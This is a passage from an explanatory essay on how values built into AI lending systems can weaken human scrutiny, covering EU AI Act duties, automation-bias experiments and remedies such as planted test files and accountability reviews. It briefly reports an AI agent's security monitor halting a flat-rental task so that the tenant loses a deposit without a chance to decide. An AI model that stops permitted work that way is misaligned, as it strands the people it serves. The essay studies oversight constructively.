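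The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Deployers that neglect these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

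A lender must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a credit-scoring system. The assessment has to list the groups of people likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer and the arrangements for human oversight.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending. A more general duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough took effect in February 2025. It is too early to see how the duties for high-risk systems change lenders' behaviour.

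These requirements cover most of what moral vigilance involves. The rights assessment could be particularly useful at our lender, because someone who has to list the groups a policy affects may think of carers before the model refuses any. The requirement to give overseers authority might also help professionals like those Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed, who were unsure when to override an AI.

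Lenders could nevertheless satisfy much of this with paperwork. The Act provides for a standard questionnaire to help with the rights assessment, and in similar cases it lets deployers rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. A busy compliance department could therefore reuse the provider's document, which may not mention employment gaps. The Act also treats banks that already follow EU rules on internal governance as having met the duty to monitor the system. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a file, so a forty-second review might comply if the lender could show that the officer had enough training and support.

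The provision on automation bias has a similar weakness. An organisation can easily document awareness of a bias with a training certificate, but that awareness doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Drivers in Nilsson's experiment knew the limits of their cruise control and still braked too late.

The Act's maximum fine is large, so it isn't obviously the kind of weak penalty Tenbrunsel and Messick studied. The Act's practical strength will depend on how often regulators investigate and what they look at. An inspector who asks only for training records will encourage lenders to produce them, but officers would have a reason to read the files if an inspector picked 50 refusals and asked them to explain each one.

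### Developers that hold back their own models

A formal test can also stop a release. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Refusing a product is one of the signs of real influence that Biddle and colleagues suggest looking for.

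In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is little evidence on whether formal tests keep people vigilant.

Developers made both decisions. A deployer that learns of such a decision might check more carefully because a leading model had failed, or less carefully because it concludes that the developer wouldn't release a bad one.

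### Whether the vendor or the user should hold the line

Developers and deployers also disagree about who has the right to set ethical limits. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

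The department argued that the law and the military chain of command should determine how the armed forces use a tool they have bought, and that a private company nobody elected should not be able to veto lawful operations. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law hadn't kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

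Both arguments have some force. A vendor knows how its model fails and can refuse the same dangerous use to every customer, but it usually can't see what a particular customer is doing. The customer knows the purpose and the people affected, and is legally accountable for the result, but may not want to notice harm that serves its goals. The vendor also has a conflict of interest, because refusing a customer costs it money.

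The same division exists at our lender. The vendor can rule out the use of ethnicity for all its customers. It can't easily know that this lender's rule on employment gaps excludes parents returning to work, so those parents would be unprotected if the vendor set all the ethical limits. A lender with sole control could remove the protection against ethnic discrimination, or instruct the model to use a lawful substitute for ethnicity.

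The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense was about contractual limits, which both sides could read and argue over. Values that a developer trains into a model are less visible. A customer may discover one only when the model refuses an order, and may never discover that the model would follow an order the customer assumed it would refuse.

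## Ways to build values into AI without weakening human scrutiny

The most useful remedies leave a model's values in place and try to keep people scrutinizing it. Different remedies address different ways that scrutiny weakens. For example, a pause before the AI's answer appears may reduce automation complacency, but it won't stop a manager from extending the model's use to mortgages. Researchers have tested several remedies with ordinary AI or older automation, but never with a model whose visible values had made people less vigilant.

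### Thinking before the answer appears

A loan officer who sees "refuse" on the screen before reading the file can end up reading it for reasons to agree. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think first. They asked 199 online workers to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

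| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Saw the AI's suggestion at once | 56% | 8% |
| Had to choose, wait or click first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% if they had to think first. Even with the delay, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. Overall scores were almost the same with and without the delay, so people who had to think first must also have rejected more of the AI's good advice. A lender that counted only total accuracy would see no benefit. The delay is worth having if the AI's mistakes do more harm than the mistakes people make by rejecting its good advice, as they might if the AI's mistakes were all in decisions about carers.

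Officers' opinions would be a poor guide to which design to use, because participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong.

These workers had little reason to care about the meals. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), studies in which experts did tasks from their own work found much weaker automation bias, or none. The experiment may therefore exaggerate both the problem among loan officers and the benefit of the remedy. But an earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in experts as well as beginners when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

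A later test gave weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify each plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People asked only about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those asked only the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than those asked neither. Asking both questions didn't help. One analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions question to less accurate reviews than no question.

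So there is little reason to put such questions on every file. Making the officer decide first wouldn't necessarily help carers either, because if she follows the lender's policy she will refuse them too. It makes more sense to ask the manager, once, what the lender is assuming about why people stop working when it requires unbroken employment. Officers could still decide a few files a week without the AI, mainly to keep in practice.

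### Making people answerable

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the problem that accountability is meant to solve. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half had an aid that announced all but six of the events. These students overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, whereas students without the aid overlooked 0.18. The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. Similarly, a lender with a good model could make fewer bad decisions in total but more of the kind the model doesn't flag.

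Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who felt accountable were less likely to rely uncritically on the automation. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors from such reliance when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

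In contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more conscientious. Perhaps professionals who already feel responsible for an aircraft gain little from a researcher's reminder, while an officer who believes that the model makes the decision might gain more.

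If a loan officer must explain her decision only when she overrides the model, agreeing with it is the easy choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements. The lender could pick ten of each officer's decisions a month, whether or not she followed the model, and ask her to explain them.

This remedy is meant to reduce responsibility shifting and complacency, and its main drawback is defensive behaviour. An officer who is held accountable only for loans that go bad will refuse any doubtful applicant, so the ten decisions should include refusals. She also needs enough time and a real choice.

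### Planting faults

Bombs in luggage are so rare that airport screeners could easily stop expecting them. Many airports therefore use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real bag. Threats then appear more often, and screeners get regular feedback on whether they found them. At many airports, rules based on EU regulation require screeners who find too few to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

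The planted threat images have to be convincing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports ratings of 600 images by 51 screeners at a European airport. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats placed in bags and 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray. Screeners at this airport found 88% of planted threats, but some may have learned to spot the fakes. The researchers didn't test whether planted threats help people find real ones.

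A lender could apply the bonus scheme that Yin and colleagues proposed to moral problems. It could invent an applicant who has just returned from parental leave and has a good repayment record, then show the officer a recommendation to refuse. This guards against complacency and lets the lender measure moral vigilance, which it can't do from overrides alone.

The lender won't plant problems it has never thought of, so it should ask outsiders, such as a carers' charity or a debt adviser, to write some of the files. It must also keep the invented applicants out of its real records and tell staff that the practice exists so they don't feel tricked.

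To limit fatigue, the EU also restricts airport screeners to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over such a period. Short sessions for people reading an AI's refusals are therefore only a sensible guess.

### Models that return the choice

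A model can use its values to draw someone's attention to a moral question without deciding it for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured six kinds of model behaviour that help people stay in charge. It tested 25 models on 500 invented requests for each behaviour, and another model scored the answers.

| What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respect a user's unusual values | 42% |
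| Correct a false statement without being asked | 40% |
| Leave an important life decision to the user | 39% |
| Help a student without giving away the answer | 34% |
| Refuse to act as a partner or a personal professional | 33% |
| Ask about crucial missing information | 24% |

On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 60% and xAI's 18%. Answers typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The newest models tested were much better at asking for missing information, scoring between 62% and 81%, so developers can evidently improve this behaviour. But newer models can also do worse than older ones. Claude models that scored around 90% at refusing personal relationships were followed by models that scored between 12% and 24%.

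All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe what a lender would buy today, and a lender needs to test each new version. The tests also used single requests and measured what models wrote rather than what people did next. Anthropic's models supported human agency best overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values, which suggests that a model trained to speak up may also push people towards its own view.

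At our lender, the model could show the manager that a proposed rule will refuse loans to most parents returning to work, and prompt her to decide whether she wants that. She would have to use her own judgement, and couldn't later say that she didn't know. Plain moral wording reduced cheating in the delegation experiments, so the label on a control could read "fewer defaults, more refusals of returning parents".

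Having a model ask before it acts is most useful when the action is hard to undo. It should ask before sending a refusal letter, for example, but not before sorting files. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a model should need more confidence about what the user wants before it does something irreversible, and warn that constant requests for confirmation teach people to approve without reading.

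Bhatia and Neuman also describe how stopping a task can do harm. In their example, an AI agent pays a deposit on a flat, the letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's full bank history, and a security monitor ends the process. The tenant loses the deposit without getting a chance to decide. For the same reason, a lending model that objects to a rule should pass the application to a person instead of leaving it in a queue. Bhatia and Neuman suspect that if systems become very good at repairing such failures, developers may take less care to prevent them, which would be a form of risk compensation.

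### Whether warnings change what people do

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude had a browser tool in which a second AI looked for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. The tool hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second.

All but one of the participants said it made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They questioned or checked the chatbot's answer in their next message 10.8% of the time after a visible warning and 8.7% of the time after a hidden one, a difference that could be due to chance.

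Participants also reported doing less of five kinds of checking while the warnings were visible, although the drop was statistically clear only for seeking other viewpoints (from 3.6 to 2.9 on a five-point scale). The warnings may not have caused the drop, because the study had no comparison group and its two surveys asked about different periods. But some participants described crowding out directly. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said of working without the tool, "I sometimes don't think to check."

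Their confidence was misplaced, because in a test on 100 conversations the tool agreed with the researchers only 75% of the time about whether there was a problem. This is the closest evidence so far that people may take the lack of a warning from an AI as approval, although the AI was a separate checker and most of its warnings were about reliability rather than ethics.

After the study, 26 of the 45 said they checked answers more than before. If their reports are accurate, using warnings temporarily to teach people to check answers may work better than keeping the warnings permanently.

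A lending model could avoid some of this loss of scrutiny by reporting what it hasn't checked. A loan officer who reads "I checked that this decision doesn't use sex or ethnicity, but not whether the policy is fair to carers" knows what is left for her to check, whereas "No problems found" gives her little reason to look further. Nobody has tested such a message, and officers would probably stop reading it if it were the same on every file.

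### What developers can publish

General claims that a model is "aligned" or "fair" encourage risk compensation and crowding out because deployers can't tell from them where to keep checking. A lender who read only that the lending AI built by Gaudeul and colleagues was "fair" would not know that it still used age and income, or that leaving out gender and nationality had lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

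A vendor could publish how often the model wrongly refuses applicants from particular groups, which groups its tests left out, and when it last ran the tests. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that vendors communicate clearly about their systems and that users meet standards for understanding them.

People respond to faults they can see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. General disclaimers may become less effective over time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests they work best for new users or short exchanges, and that systems could show them only where errors are especially likely. A vendor should therefore put the warning about employment gaps on the files that have gaps, as well as in the system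 card.

Disclosure could also make people less careful. After disclosing, the vendor may feel less obliged to the lender, as the coin-jar experiment suggested, and the lender may assume that the model handles everything not on the list.

Even accurate knowledge of a system's failures may not keep people alert. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could miss events, and thought it caught 81% of them when it caught 94%, but they overlooked about four in ten of the events it missed. Published failure rates will probably be more useful to a manager deciding what to use the model for, who has time to act on them, than to an officer halfway through a pile of files. The vendor can help both by pairing each known failure with a task, such as "compare refusals with and without a career break every month".

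### What deployers can do

When several people could check a model, each may assume that another has done it. A lender, for example, should name one person who is responsible for the model's use and can suspend it without the sales department's approval. This won't help if she has no time for the job or if her bonus depends on the number of loans made.

A human reviewer's attention is better spent on purposes and plans than on each small step. Programmers rejected far more of Claude's plans than of its individual commands, and a lending policy is easier to judge than the four-thousandth decision made under it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three kinds of oversight: approving every decision, watching for exceptions, and setting aims and then reviewing totals. Reviewing totals takes the least time per decision, but it reveals harm to individuals late, so a lender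 also needs people to read some complete files.

Every new use of the model should prompt a new review, because that is when risk compensation happens. If the lender wants to extend the model to mortgages, someone who didn't choose the model should decide whether the old tests still apply. The same person could judge the new debt-collection policy, since she has no good deed of her own that she might use to excuse it.

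The lender should put its most important limits into the model's instructions, since explicit bans worked better than general appeals to honesty in the delegation experiments. Its staff need explicit instructions too, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews had asked for. A rule might let an officer hold any refusal she thinks unjust, even if it follows the policy, without the held file counting against her targets. Without that protection, she may keep quiet about problems that the other remedies help her notice.

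A lender can't leave preventing automation bias to the vendor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that deployers control some of the causes, such as motivation and working conditions.

Training could slow moral deskilling. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe three-hour sessions in which small groups find the ethical problems in a realistic case, choose measures to address them and argue about the trade-offs. They use a deliberately incomplete checklist and plenty of discussion so that participants don't think ticking every box is enough. They have piloted the sessions but haven't shown that participants catch more problems at work afterwards.

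### When to remove a check

Each of these remedies takes time or attention, and tired people check poorly. If a lender adopted all of them in full, its loan officers would probably end up clicking through prompts without reading them.

Some human checks also do more harm than good. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that organisations often adopt AI to overcome human errors, then appoint the same humans to oversee it. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made a good AI's results worse, and some professionals overrode a fair AI to favour people of their own nationality.

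Suppose the model makes 28 harmful decisions in 1,000, and an officer catches 14% of them, as in the earlier example about effort. She prevents about four harms. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 972 sound decisions, she causes about ten. If all these harms are equally serious, her check is worth keeping only if she wrongly changes fewer than 0.4% of the sound decisions. The lender can estimate her catch rate by using planted files, and her mistakes by having a colleague re-examine each override.

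If a human check fails this test, the lender should drop it only for that kind of harm. An officer who adds nothing to the model's check for ethnic discrimination may still be the only person who would notice harm to the carers. The lender should also remove a prompt if it hasn't changed anyone's decision for several months, and a warning if people dismiss it nearly every time and a sample of those dismissals shows they were right to.

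### The remedies in one lending office

Our lender could divide the work as follows.

| When | What happens | Main route it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | The responsible manager asks which applicants the vendor's tests left out, and tries the model on old files from those groups | Crowding out |
| When setting the policy | The model states who will lose out, and the manager records her reasons for accepting or changing the rule | Responsibility shifting |
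| On borderline applications | An officer decides before she sees the recommendation | Moral deskilling |
| Every month | Officers read a sample of refusals with some planted files, and explain some of their own decisions | Automation complacency |
| Before any new use | Someone who didn't choose the model reviews the plan | Risk compensation and moral licensing |

The borderline applications go to loan officers because people seem to add most there. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found in a case study of lending that human judgement was particularly important in ambiguous cases.

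The monthly reading needn't take more time than the lender already spends reviewing refusals. Forty seconds on each of 4,000 refusals a year adds up to about 44 hours, in which officers could instead read 133 files for 20 minutes each, say 100 real refusals chosen at random and 33 planted ones. If 5% of refusals affect carers, the 100 real files will include about five of them on average, and have a 99% chance of including at least one. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each file and reads several together is more likely to see what they have in common.

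A problem that affects only one refusal in 200 has about a 39% chance of appearing in the sample at all, so the lender also needs to study complaints and compare refusal rates between groups. With 33 planted files, the measured catch rate could easily be 17 points too high or too low. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 60% to 10% across the office, but not to rank the officers.

Most refusals would then go out without a careful human reading. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender there might have to involve an officer in each refusal. Applicants everywhere should be able to reach an officer who can reverse the decision.

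A lender with many branches could also run a version of the direct test described at the start. It could give branches different descriptions of the model's values to read, then compare how many of the moral problems in the planted files each branch catches.
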